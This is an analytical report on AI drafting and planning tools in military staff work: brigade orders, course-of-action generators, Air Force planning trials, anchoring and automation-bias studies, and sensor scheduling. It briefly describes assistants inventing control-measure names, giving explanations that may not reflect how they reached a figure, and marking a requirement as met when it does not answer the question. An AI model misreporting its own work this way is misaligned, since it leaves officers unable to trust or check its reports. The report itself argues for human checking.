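Early orders can help a great deal. According to Bell, a brigade at Fort Polk usually publishes its order for a defence at about the time Geronimo sends out reconnaissance, and the battalions then struggle to get ready. His brigade finished its order 72 hours ahead. The battalions put in all their planned obstacles, rehearsed and then added more, and the defence held against three chemical attacks and an attempt to break through with robots. Nobody ran the same defence without AI, and the brigade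 had also brought more than 500 drones, so it is hard to know how much the drafting tools contributed. Finishing early also gave the battalions three days to act on any mistake in the order. If it had put a minefield in the wrong place, they might have noticed in that time, or they might have spent it digging there.

All this work makes changes laborious. If the brigade in the river example moves its crossing from 04:00 to 05:00, that affects when the artillery fires smoke, when the bridging company arrives, which unit has the road and when each company wakes its soldiers. The captains found that every refinement meant updating timelines, tasks, matrices and rehearsal materials. They write that staffs without AI spend disproportionate effort keeping their documents consistent, and that the tools took over much of that work.

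The U.S. Army guide also advises staffs not to fill in the synchronisation matrix before the war game, because if the plan changes, someone must update every related cell, and each missed cell compounds the error. Software that regenerates all the documents together avoids most of these mismatches, but it also copies a wrong time in the draft into every document. Staff then cannot catch the error by comparing the timeline with the matrix, as they can when different people build the two.

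If a battalion has copied yesterday's version of the brigade's documents into its own plan, regenerating those documents does not update the battalion's plan. Someone still has to tell the battalion which line changed.

### Errors at Fort Polk, and what the staff kept from the AI

The brigade produced three complete operation orders in about 23 hours each, which left the battalions two-thirds of the available time. The captains say this is much faster than most brigade staffs manage at a training centre, but they give no figures for other brigades.

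The AI output contained wrong unit designations and inverted phase lines. It also gave control measures, which are map markings such as boundaries and checkpoints, plausible names that did not exist in the original order. Some calculated movement times were off by 30 to 60 minutes. A wrong unit designation can give a task to a battalion that isn't expecting it and leave another battalion idle. The captains warn that any of these mistakes in a published order could lead troops to fire on their own side or miss a link-up.

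The section chiefs caught the errors, and the captains credit training and discipline. That is encouraging, but such an account can include only errors that somebody caught. The Modern War Institute article does not give the number of errors per order or mention whether battalions found others later. The conditions also favoured the tools, which ran on an unclassified network with a working connection that an enemy would try to cut in combat.

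The staff did not use AI to determine the commander's intent, choose the decisive operation, authorise fires, accept risk, sign orders or develop courses of action. The captains defend these limits on principle, arguing that officers are commissioned to take command responsibility and that no machine can take it on. Bell agrees about intent but had a more practical reason for keeping AI away from courses of action. "Large language models don't really understand three-dimensional space," he told reporters, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). Models are improving quickly, and a better one could remove Bell's objection but not the captains', so a brigade that adopts these limits should decide which reason it accepts.

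The boundary is also less clear in practice than in that list. Suppose the plans officer says that a company should "hold them up at the stream". A drafting tool could write that the company will delay the enemy, which allows the company to fall back gradually, or that it will block the enemy, which means letting nobody through. The Army has its own definitions of such verbs, which differ from the dictionary's. The officer still devised the plan, but the tool's choice of verb could determine whether the company stays and fights, and only someone who remembers what the officer meant can check that choice.

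Bell put the AI on the staffs "where we could control it" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach*, 2026), and each staff section built its own bot. The captains recommend more structure, with a single authoritative version of each document, version control and a named person who validates each type of product. They write that a brigade that adopts AI without these is worse off than one that doesn't adopt it. The exercise did not test that claim, but separate bots make it easy for several versions of one plan to circulate.

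### Fourteen students against two

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes a more direct comparison at the Army's Command and General Staff College. Fourteen student officers carried out a mission analysis by the usual methods, while two others did the same job with AI agents they built on Palantir's Vantage platform. One agent took in the order, the doctrine and the commander's guidance, and listed tasks, assumptions and shortages. A second handled intelligence. A third combined the results into a timeline, a problem statement and a mission statement. The two officers later added a fourth to make the briefing slides.

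The fourteen students took about five hours, or roughly 70 hours of staff time. The pair took two hours, including one to set up the agents, for a total of four hours of staff time. Weist and Kepley scored the AI briefing as 60 percent equivalent to the human one. Excluding slides that depended heavily on graphics raised the score to 90 percent, because the agents could describe maps and diagrams but not draw them. They judged the AI's problem and mission statements clearer than the students', but the AI briefing lacked a risk assessment, an omission they traced to gaps in the agents' instructions.

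The percentages are hard to interpret. A score of 100 meant an exact match with the human product, so a mistake that both teams made would raise the AI's score and an improvement would lower it. Weist and Kepley report one trial and mention no independent graders. They list two hours for the pair's setup and generation but no time for checking, although they call human validation essential. The trial stopped at mission analysis, so nobody wrote an order or tried to carry one out. On the other hand, the agents ran on models comparable to GPT-4.1, which are well behind those available in late 2026. The result is decent evidence that two people can quickly produce a usable first text, but it gives little indication of whether a battalion could safely act on it.

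The agent that made the slides had no access to the original scenario and worked only from what the other agents had written. If the first agent missed a restriction in the order, the last one could not restore it.

*Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes a prototype from another project at the college, in which one agent acts as chief of staff and assigns work to eight specialist agents. One of the eight develops courses of action and writes operation orders, work that the Fort Polk brigade partly reserved for people. In such a system, software could use a draft several times before any officer reads it.

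Noll and McConnell also report a classroom test in which they told the model to cite its sources and to stop and ask when information was missing or contradictory. The students still caught it giving what they considered too little weight to enemy bridging equipment on one route. They noticed because they were following the same reports. Officers who saw only the final assessment would have found the problem much harder to spot.

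### An order that is also a data file

An Army operation order is mostly prose for officers to read, but in air operations other software reads the order too. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) examines the joint air tasking cycle, a 72-hour process that produces the air tasking order for one day of missions. Senior commanders' guidance takes up the first 12 hours. Planners then develop and rank targets until 36 hours before the flying day, and match them with weapons and aircraft until 18 hours before. They write the order in the next six hours and send it out about 12 hours before the flying day.

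The order gives each mission's number, aircraft type, call sign, radio frequency, target location and time on target. For refuelling, it specifies the tanker, the meeting point and the amount of fuel for each aircraft. The order follows a fixed message format, also available in XML, a common way of structuring data for software. A separate document, the special instructions, contains guidance for aircrews.

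An officer who reads an odd departure time may ask where it came from. Software that loads a radio frequency can check that the field is complete and the number is within the permitted range, but a wrong frequency within that range will pass. Similarly, a target location with two digits swapped will pass if it is still inside the area of operations.

Flying units also start work before this order exists. They agree in advance to provide a set number of aircraft with standard weapons. Planners at the air operations centre then match targets to units and assign those units the detailed mission planning. If a commander adds a target after the list closes, the planners must take aircraft from another mission, which affects tankers, escorts and the rest of the schedule.

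Old versions are particularly dangerous. In recent practice, staffs have built the target list mostly in spreadsheets and slides, and different headquarters often hold different copies. If new information moves a site from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner with yesterday's spreadsheet may still send aircraft to bomb it.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose a system that would keep all the data in one place, schedule aircraft with the kind of algorithms that delivery companies use, and generate the order for people to review. Existing Air Force software already generates the order from the planners' finished schedule. Under the proposal, language models would have a narrow role, such as writing the special instructions and preparing versions for allies.

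They expect that producing the order would then take only as long as reviewing it. Human review would become the most obvious place to save more time, and they warn that leaders may press for fewer people and quicker decisions. They also worry that officers will cross-check less because they assume the system has already done it. Part of this arrangement is already in use. Once a person approves, Maven can send target information and fire orders directly to artillery units.

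### A link-up missed by fifteen minutes

Suppose the brigade in the river example receives its division's order at 17:00 and sends a warning order at 18:00. In that order, the brigade tells one battalion to drive that night to a crossroads, meet a bridging company there at 03:00 and escort it to a hiding place near the river. The route is 30 kilometres of forest track, where trucks can manage 15 kilometres an hour in the dark. The drive therefore takes two hours, and the battalion should leave at 01:00. The assistant instead uses 24 kilometres an hour, a speed for good roads. It calculates a 75-minute drive and writes a departure time of 01:45 in the draft. This 45-minute error is within the range that the Fort Polk staff reported.

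The battalion plans to leave at 01:45. It schedules refuelling for 00:30, lets the drivers sleep until then and books a slot on the road. It leaves on time and reaches the crossroads at 03:45. The bridging company arrived there at 03:00 with orders to wait at most half an hour, because drones can easily spot its trucks, and left at 03:30.

The brigade's full order isn't due until 16:00. When the link-up fails, the commander has not chosen a crossing site, let alone signed the order. Yet several people could have caught the mistake:

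| Time | Who could catch it | How | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:45 | Movement planner at the brigade | Recalculate with the speed for forest tracks | The warning order is due in fifteen minutes |
| 17:55 | Officer who approves the warning order | Ask what speed the departure time assumes | The draft shows the time without the calculation |
| 18:30 | Battalion operations officer | Work out the route separately | The brigade's time looks settled |
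| 21:00 | Company commanders | Ask drivers who know the track | They have little time and many other tasks |
| 00:30 | Bridging company | Compare timings with the battalion by radio | It is keeping radio silence |
| 04:30 | Brigade staff at the war game | Check march rates over difficult ground, as Army guidance requires | The link-up has already failed |

The last row assumes that mission analysis and course-of-action development take half the planning time, as Army guidance suggests. On that assumption, the formal check of march rates comes ten and a half hours after the warning order that depends on it. A staff that uses AI to send warning orders faster should do this check earlier for any movement that starts immediately.

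Corrections also become harder to make as the evening goes on. At 17:45, somebody only has to change one number. At 21:00, the battalion has to wake its drivers earlier and ask for a new slot on the road. By 00:30, it has half an hour to finish refuelling, which has only just begun.

An officer approved the warning order, so an approval gate would not have been enough. That officer needed to see "30 km at 24 km/h" beside the departure time. Anyone who knew the track could then have objected within seconds. Ordinary route-planning software could also calculate the travel time, using a speed limit for each type of road, and flag a departure time that doesn't fit.

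### Human drafts go wrong too

Human staffs make these mistakes without AI. They miscalculate march times, and they were sending out incomplete plans long before language models existed. The plan without an order of march that Pitts described came from a human staff. AI may reduce some errors. The Fort Polk captains found it less error-prone than people at extracting tasks from the division's order. Their executive officer also used a tool to generate awkward questions for a staff meeting, such as what happens to the artillery plan if the main attack breaks through thirty minutes early.

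Parallel planning creates the basic risk, whoever writes the draft. Nobody has published a comparison of errors in human and AI drafts from similar exercises, so it would be premature to claim that AI drafts contain more. But people do seem to find errors in AI drafts differently from how they find them in human drafts.

A single question exposed the missing order of march because no drafting tool had filled the gap. A hurried human draft often has blanks, crossed-out times or a note to check something, which show a reader where to look. AI errors are written in the same clean prose as the rest of the draft, and a draft that looks finished can also anchor reviewers' judgment.

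Units also have a harder time questioning an assistant's figures than a person's. If a captain calculated the departure time, the battalion can call and ask which speed the captain used, but an officer who approved an assistant's draft may not know. The assistant can explain the number on request, but its explanation may not reflect how it arrived at the number, so somebody has to redo the calculation.

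The Fort Polk tools could turn a twenty-minute talk into an order in half an hour, but the section chiefs read no faster than before. The brigade used some of the time it saved for war-gaming, which averaged a little over four hours. Another headquarters might use all of the saved time to send orders sooner, leaving its checkers with more to read and no extra time.

An AI check of the drafts helps only if it is independent. A battalion that gives the brigade's warning order to the same model, with the same map data, could get the same 01:45 back and take it as confirmation.

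## How AI-written options and drafts pull commanders' judgment

A wrong figure in a draft can mislead even an officer who distrusts it. Suppose the brigade's movement planner thinks the assistant's 01:45 departure time leaves too little margin and changes it to 01:30. The battalion needed to leave at 01:00, so even with the correction it will reach the crossroads at 03:30, just as the bridging company drives away.

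Psychologists call this anchoring, the pull of a first figure, option or draft on later judgment. Automation bias is a different problem, in which people accept a machine's output without enough checking. A planner with this bias would keep 01:45 even after a driver warned that the track was slow. A draft can also narrow the options a staff considers. If an assistant offers three plans that all use road bridges, the staff may compare them carefully and never ask about the ford six kilometres upstream.

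Each effect needs its own test, because a staff could correct every wrong number in the three bridge plans and still never think of the ford. To detect anchoring, researchers give two groups different first figures and compare their answers. For automation bias, they plant an error and see who follows it. For narrowing, they can ask another staff to plan without the assistant and look for options that only that staff found.

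### Measuring the pull of a first figure

Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman proposed a measure of anchoring in 1995. Researchers ask two groups the same question, but first show one group a low figure and the other a high one. The anchoring index is:

(median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose two groups of officers estimate how long the brigade will need to cross the river. They have the same maps and bridging data, but the first group's draft gives 6 hours and the second's gives 14. The first group's median estimate is 8 hours and the second's is 12. The index is (12 − 8) ÷ (14 − 6), or 0.5, which means the gap between the groups' estimates was half the gap between their drafts. The index would be about 0 if all the officers had ignored the drafts and 1 if they had all copied them.

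A comparison group that sees no draft can show which draft's figure influenced people more. If that group's median is 9 hours, the low draft moved people one hour of the three between that median and the draft's figure, and the high draft moved them three hours of five.

The index doesn't measure accuracy, and anchoring on a good figure can improve an estimate. If the crossing takes 12 hours, the officers with the high draft were right and those with no draft were off by three hours.

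*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes anchoring as one of the most widely replicated findings about human decisions. Commanders are probably susceptible too, but nobody knows how large the effect is in a headquarters. The anchoring index compares the answers of people given different starting points, so it can't be calculated from an operation, which has only one draft. An army could calculate it in training by giving each half of a class a different draft.

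### What COA-GPT shows a commander

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a US Army research program that uses a language model to write courses of action. Its standing instructions include short extracts from doctrine about forms of attack and defence. The user adds the objective, the terrain and every known unit with its position. In the published test, a task force had to cross a river with four bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side.

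The model gives each plan a name, such as "Operation Multiple Bridges", a paragraph explaining the strategy and one command for every friendly unit. A unit can either move to a point, fighting anything it meets on the way, or engage a particular enemy unit. Software draws these commands as arrows on a map. The commander sees the map, the name and the explanation, and can ask for changes in ordinary language before approving the plan.

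Three features of this design could encourage anchoring. The model is instructed to argue in its explanation that the plan is feasible, acceptable and suitable, so the commander first learns about the plan from a text written to justify it. The program simulates the plan only after the commander has approved it, so the commander sees the likely losses when they already favour that plan. The program can offer several options, but in the test it was prompted for only one.

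Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the program and ran each plan ten times in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. The score rewarded crossing bridges and destroying enemy units, and penalised retreats and losses. The best version's average score was 3.4 percent below a human expert's. The program's plans lost more friendly units than the expert did, possibly because each unit received only one command at the start, while the expert could redirect units throughout.

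That best version received human feedback, but the feedback was scripted. The first instruction, for example, was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The test measured how well the plans performed after two sensible corrections, but not whether a commander who had just read the first plan would think of those corrections.

The models in that test were versions of GPT-4, which are now very old. In July 2026 the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) described a newer version of the software at a large Army exercise in California, where leaders could direct it by drawing on a shared map. The laboratory hopes to cut planning from hours or days to seconds. It still calls the program an experimental testbed and gives no results on the quality of decisions.

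Ranking options can also keep a commander from examining some of them. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a major's unit comes under attack while the enemy jams its radios. Planning software offers three plans in order of expected success. The first two have much better estimated odds, so the major studies only those. That is sensible with only a few minutes to decide, but it means nobody will notice if the software has underrated the third plan.

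### The Air Force's planning contests

The US Air Force has run the largest public trials of AI-generated options. In its DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments, software teams build planning tools in a couple of weeks and military operators test them. The Air Force said the tools in the first experiment, in summer 2025, made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

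The second experiment was about choosing weapons for a set of targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that human staff produced three options in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Some of the AI options would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as a sensor that didn't suit the weather. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software as about as accurate as the humans. The two accounts are compatible, since the humans also made errors. Henley reports that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90.

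Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An officer who spent half a minute on each would need two and a half hours to read one problem's solutions. In practice, a person or program has to filter or rank them, which can narrow the officer's choice as much as using a tool that produces only three options.

The third experiment took place in September 2025. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools generated courses of action in under a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid. Humans took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met the same standard.

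This comparison favours the software because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Henley gives no scores for the other tools. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the operators unfamiliar problems that mixed air, sea, space and electronic warfare, and put them under stress. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The company with the best tool had also cleaned up the briefing data so that its software could read everything. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating options is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

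The experiment also did not solve the weather problem from the previous round. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added airfield closures and delays by hand.

Even with these caveats, the result is impressive. People under time pressure forget what they have read, and a tool that keeps track of every missile's range could spare a tired staff many bad plans. But the figures cover only what the tools and the humans wrote, not which option a commander would have chosen after seeing the tool's list, or whether that choice would have been better than one made without it.

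One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, and came to trust the tools more as a result. Most officers would probably like to use an assistant this way, but starting from a draft also anchors their judgment to it. Whether Nguyen's teams found and fixed the remaining 20% matters more than how quickly they received the rest.

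*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes how the Air Force connected several tools in May 2026 as part of a larger experiment called MASH. One tool recommended actions against a target, another ranked the weapons and other means for each action, and a final tool built courses of action around the ranked pairs of actions and means. If the first tool leaves out the option of jamming a radar, the officer may see a varied list of options that all involve bombing it.

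A captain at MASH said the team could complete five or six taskings in the time one used to take. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that data analysis was continuing and that early trends showed faster decisions and potentially more viable options. The published accounts give no percentage of viable options like the one from the third DASH experiment.

### Do officers go along with the machine?

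The most direct evidence of a language model anchoring a military staff comes from a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a team with access to Donovan, a planning assistant that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it, but the players asked it for a plan as soon as they were allowed to. The plan looked sound but did not account for resource limits. The players took thirty minutes to notice, and even then one of them defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

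The thirty minutes look like anchoring, while the player's remark is closer to automation bias. Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that the evidence is anecdotal. Human staffs also defend bad first ideas, and no second team received a different first plan, so nobody can say how much better the players would have done without Donovan.

An exercise at the college earlier that month points partly the other way. Student strategists had to recommend a US response to a Chinese cyberattack, and their final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation. But throughout the exercise, both the students and the AI left Taiwan out of their proposals, an omission that a human facilitator noticed. The AI may not have caused the omission, but it did nothing to correct it.

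Research on automation bias has used larger samples. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, then received advice said to come from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

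In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify each aircraft by its wings and tail. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and how thoroughly its source had supposedly been tested. Cadets wrongly switched to the AI's answer in 3.9 percent of the easier tasks, compared with 9.0 percent for the public.

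Those percentages include tasks in which the advice was correct. Looking only at wrong advice and adjusting for differences such as practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent. The cause of the gap is unclear. The cadets took the survey in 2025 and the public in 2022. The public averaged only 52 percent in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, while the cadets averaged 77 percent.

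The cadets rightly gave weight to testing. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

### An older warning from missile control

The problem is much older than language models. In the early 2000s the US Navy was developing a Tomahawk missile that operators could redirect in flight. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a computer should recommend which missile to use. Sixty-four engineering students each solved two problems on paper, one with recommendations and one without. The recommendations ranked three candidate missiles with circles, from white for a poor fit to black for the best.

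Half the students also had an intelligence report that the ranking algorithm could not use and that made its top choice wrong. The rankings made students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate overall. Students with a wrong recommendation made more mistakes than those with a correct one, a difference that chance would produce about one time in 40. Wrong recommendations didn't slow students down, so they apparently gave little extra thought to the conflict with the intelligence report.

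The designers then removed the rankings from the next prototype. They let the software find every missile with enough fuel and the right warhead, a tedious task with clear rules, and left the choice among those missiles to the operator.

### Faster decisions and better ones

In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) warn against assuming that a "support" system supports its user. Published experiments often don't show whether it does, because they measure different things.

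| Experiment | Speed | Quality of the options | Quality of the person's final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile retargeting | Yes | No, the researchers set the advice | Yes |
| West Point aircraft task | No | No, the researchers set the advice | Yes |
| COA-GPT in StarCraft II | Yes | Yes, by game score | No |
| DASH 2 | Yes | Yes, by validity | No separate figures |
| DASH 3 | Yes | Yes, by viability | No separate figures |
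| MASH | Yes | No percentage published | No separate figures |
| Army War College wargame | Only the delay in finding the flaw | By the players' own judgment | Observed, without a comparison team |

The experiments that measure people's choices use simple tasks with a known answer, and the ones with realistic plans mostly measure the plans. None has some commanders choose a course of action with AI help and similar commanders choose without it, then compares the outcomes.

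The gap matters because the aircraft task differs from staff work in ways that could shift the result in either direction. A commander has hours rather than seconds, and a staff that can object. The plan also goes through a war game, which should expose some bad assumptions. Cadets earned a little course credit for taking part, whereas a commander is responsible for lives. These differences suggest that real commanders would check more than the cadets did.

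But the cadets committed to an answer before they saw any advice. In a headquarters, the assistant's draft may come first, so nobody has an earlier judgment to defend. The cadets could also see the aircraft's wing, while a commander may have to search other documents to find a bad assumption about enemy reserves. And the commander may not know that the assistant wrote the first version, because a plan that six officers have edited looks like the staff's considered view, even if they all started from the same draft.

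The cadets are also at the start of their careers. A colonel with twenty years' experience may spot an implausible crossing time at once, or may have less practice with AI and misjudge where it fails. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants and with mid-career and senior officers. The studies show that people can follow bad machine advice in military tasks and that some groups follow it much less often than others, but they can't be used to estimate how often a brigade commander would follow it.

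### When people should listen more

People can also misuse advice by trusting it too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct output. They report that in their own experiment, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of tasks and the public in 45 percent, which would make undue distrust far more common than undue trust.

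That figure is probably too high. The 236 cadets had five easier tasks each, and four of the nine experimental conditions gave AI advice, so about 524 tasks should have included advice. The study counts 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include tasks in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the answer would then be counted as rejecting the advice.

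Civilian research gives better support for the same concern. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgment, but they also put in less effort when the AI was confident. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that professional radiologists did no better on average when they received AI predictions, so expertise alone doesn't ensure that people use good advice well.

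The nine-country survey supports, up to a point, the frequent suggestion that experience cures over-reliance, but it compared people who already differed in experience and did not train anyone. In the comparison with the cadets, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, although a simple statistical model could miss a curve like the one in the earlier survey. Attending West Point did predict it, but that involves much more than learning about AI.

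There is also a strong argument for accepting some over-reliance, because a better tool can let through fewer bad plans even if its users are complacent. Suppose 70 of every 100 plans from one tool are workable, and careful officers catch 24 of the 30 bad ones, so six get through. If 97 of every 100 plans from a better tool are workable and the officers stop checking altogether, only three bad plans get through.

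The argument depends on the tool staying that good. The 97 percent in the third DASH experiment came from data the company had carefully prepared. If an enemy jams the sensors and the share of workable plans falls to 70 percent, officers who have stopped checking will let through 30 bad plans in every 100. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite also found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varies. So the officers with the most reliable software may be the least prepared when it fails. Three bad plans could also do more damage than six if their errors are more serious, such as sending a brigade over the wrong bridge.

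### What might reduce the pull

**Writing a human option first.** Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think about a problem before they consult the AI, and the Fort Polk staff went further by building its courses of action by hand. This makes sense because an officer who has already estimated nine hours will at least notice a draft that gives six. Participants in the West Point experiment answered before seeing the advice and seldom switched, which is compatible with the idea. But none of them saw the advice first, so the experiment cannot show that the order made the difference. Officers can also anchor on their own first idea, and the fact-checking experiment suggests that people may cling to it.

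A full human plan takes hours that a staff may not have. In a shorter version, the main planners would spend ten minutes writing down a crossing site, a rough duration and the assumption that worries them most before they open the draft. The staff could later use these notes to see how much the draft changed their thinking.

**Asking for several dissimilar options.** COA-GPT's instructions already require each plan to be significantly different from the others, but the published test did not examine whether this reduced anchoring. Plans can look different and still depend on the same assumption. Three plans that cross at different bridges all fail if the enemy can destroy every bridge, while a plan that uses a ford or waits for the river to fall would survive. It would be better to ask for options that depend on different assumptions, and to have an officer check that they do.

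**Hiding the rankings.** The missile experiment gives this remedy the best support, although it tested students with paper charts. Cummings and Guerlain also cite a study of pilots who faced icing in flight. Pilots with a decision aid did better than unaided pilots when its advice was accurate and worse when it was wrong. The study's researchers recommended that an imperfect aid display the situation rather than tell the pilot what to do.

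However, the students were slower without seeing a good ranking, and an officer facing 300 options cannot read them all. One compromise is to show a manageable number in random order, let the officer rank them and then reveal the software's ranking. A disagreement would prompt a closer look. The list should also include a few options that the software rejected, since the officer would otherwise not see any of them.

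**Using a separate critic.** A person outside the planning group can catch an omission, as the facilitator did in noticing that Taiwan was missing. This is only one case, and the facilitator had watched earlier classes do the same exercise. A headquarters could make an officer from another section the critic, though in a busy brigade that officer will have other work.

A second AI would be quicker, but it may be open to anchoring even if it is independent of the first. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* produced 2,430 versions of one anchoring test by combining nine language models with different prompts, questions and ways of presenting a first figure. It aimed to show that such choices can lead researchers to different conclusions, so a single reassuring test of an AI critic would be weak evidence that it resists anchoring.

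The material a critic receives probably matters as much as who or what the critic is. A critic who reads the finished river plan will tend to look for faults in the bridge crossing. If the critic receives only the mission, the map and the engineers' reports, they have to work out how to cross the river themselves and might propose the ford.

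## Choosing where sensors look

A staff that thinks of the ford still has to check the banks and the depth of the water to find out whether tanks can use it. A drone sent to do that can't watch anything else in the meantime. Sensor tasking means directing a drone, satellite, radar or other source to look at a given place at a given time. If an assistant has the tools to do this, its output can move an aircraft within minutes, before anyone has a draft order to review.

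### From a commander's question to a report

Collection management is how a headquarters decides what its sensors should look for. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023) describes it in detail. This doctrine note adds British practice to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance*, and the ministry calls parts of the note exploratory.

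The process starts with a question the commander needs answered. The US Army calls the most important of these questions priority intelligence requirements. For the river crossing, one might be whether the enemy's reserve tanks can reach the southern site before the engineers finish the bridge. The intelligence staff can't answer that directly with a sensor, so they break it into smaller questions, such as where the tanks are now and which roads can carry them. They then turn these into collection requirements. One might be to detect tracked vehicles at a certain road junction between 02:00 and 05:00, using an infrared camera, and report them within ten minutes.

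A collection manager checks that the requester is entitled to ask, that the task is feasible and that no earlier report contains the answer. The manager merges identical requests, ranks the rest by the commander's priorities and matches them to sensors until the sensors run out. Requests left without a sensor can wait for the next planning cycle or go to another headquarters. The manager puts the others on a collection task list and passes it to the units that operate the sensors. Those units plan the missions and issue the orders. The drone flies to the junction, and analysts turn its video into a report for the staff.

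Many people can ask for a sensor, but few can order one to move:

| Who | What they decide | River example |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Which questions matter most and how much risk sensors may run | Puts the enemy's reserve tanks first |
| Battalion | Nothing, but it may submit a request | Asks for a watch on a forest road |
| Collection management authority | What sensors may collect at all, within law and policy | Forbids flights across a nearby border |
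| Collection requirements manager | Which requests get a sensor | Assigns a drone to the forest road |
| Collection operations manager | How the sensor does the task | Picks the drone's height, route and timing |
| Joint collection management board | Priorities when commands compete for sensors | Chooses between two claims on one radar aircraft |

A collection manager can task only the sensors that the headquarters formally commands. The brigade can therefore send its own drones to the river, but it has to ask the division to send the division's drones. In a large operation, staff officers first try to settle competing claims in a working group, and the board's chair decides the rest. A brigade has a simpler process, and one officer may do both managers' jobs.

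### Where an assistant comes in

Headquarters could use help choosing where sensors look. The U.S. Army's *Priority Intelligence Requirement Management in Divisions and Corps* (2025) reports that sensor data overwhelms intelligence staffs in divisions and corps, and that units often struggle to write, refine and assess their priority intelligence requirements.

A language model could draft the requirements, search old reports for answers and notice when two battalions have asked for the same thing. But a poorly drafted requirement can be met without answering the commander's question. Suppose the assistant turns the question about the reserve tanks into a requirement to count the tanks at their barracks. A satellite image from the previous afternoon could satisfy that, and the assistant would mark the requirement as met, but the commander would still not know whether the tanks had left during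 the night.

An assistant could also schedule the sensors, or change the schedule as reports arrive. If a radar detects movement, for example, the assistant could send a drone to take a closer look. The UK Ministry of Defence expects that machines will eventually break down intelligence problems, suggest solutions and task suitable sensors themselves.

Scheduling sensors is mostly arithmetic, so a language model would do better to call an ordinary optimisation program than to work out the schedule in text. But someone or something has to give the program numbers for the value of each requirement and the chance of meeting it.

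### The formula and one drone

A simple version of the scheduling problem is to choose assignments that

maximise Σ xᵢⱼ (vᵢ pᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼ)

where vᵢ is the value of requirement i, pᵢⱼ is the chance that sensor j will meet it and cᵢⱼ is the cost of using that sensor. The term xᵢⱼ is 1 if the schedule assigns sensor j to requirement i, and 0 if it doesn't. The sum covers every pair of requirement and sensor.

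A sensor's tasks cannot take more hours than the sensor has available, and each requirement gets at most one sensor, so that the formula doesn't count its value twice. A real program would also exclude impossible pairs, such as a drone and a target beyond its range.

Suppose the brigade has one drone and two requirements. Requirement A is to watch a forest road that enemy tanks could use to reach the southern site. It is worth 10, but trees hide much of the road, so the chance of success is 0.6. Requirement B is to find enemy artillery in open fields further north. It is worth 8, with a 0.9 chance of success. Both tasks put the same demands on the drone, which can do only one.

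A: 10 × 0.6 = 6.0

B: 8 × 0.9 = 7.2

The drone is already watching the forest road when the request for B arrives. The program runs again, B scores higher, and the drone flies north. The battalion at the southern site had counted on the drone for warning and put its own scouts on a different road, so it now has nobody watching the forest road. Unless someone tells the battalion that the drone has left, it may take the lack of reports to mean that the road is empty.

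The program correctly maximised the total for the brigade, but the formula had no term for breaking a commitment to one battalion. If the staff added a 2-point penalty for withdrawing a promised watch, B's score would fall to 5.2 and the drone would stay. They could also set a firm rule that no watch ends until the unit relying on it has confirmed that it has other cover.

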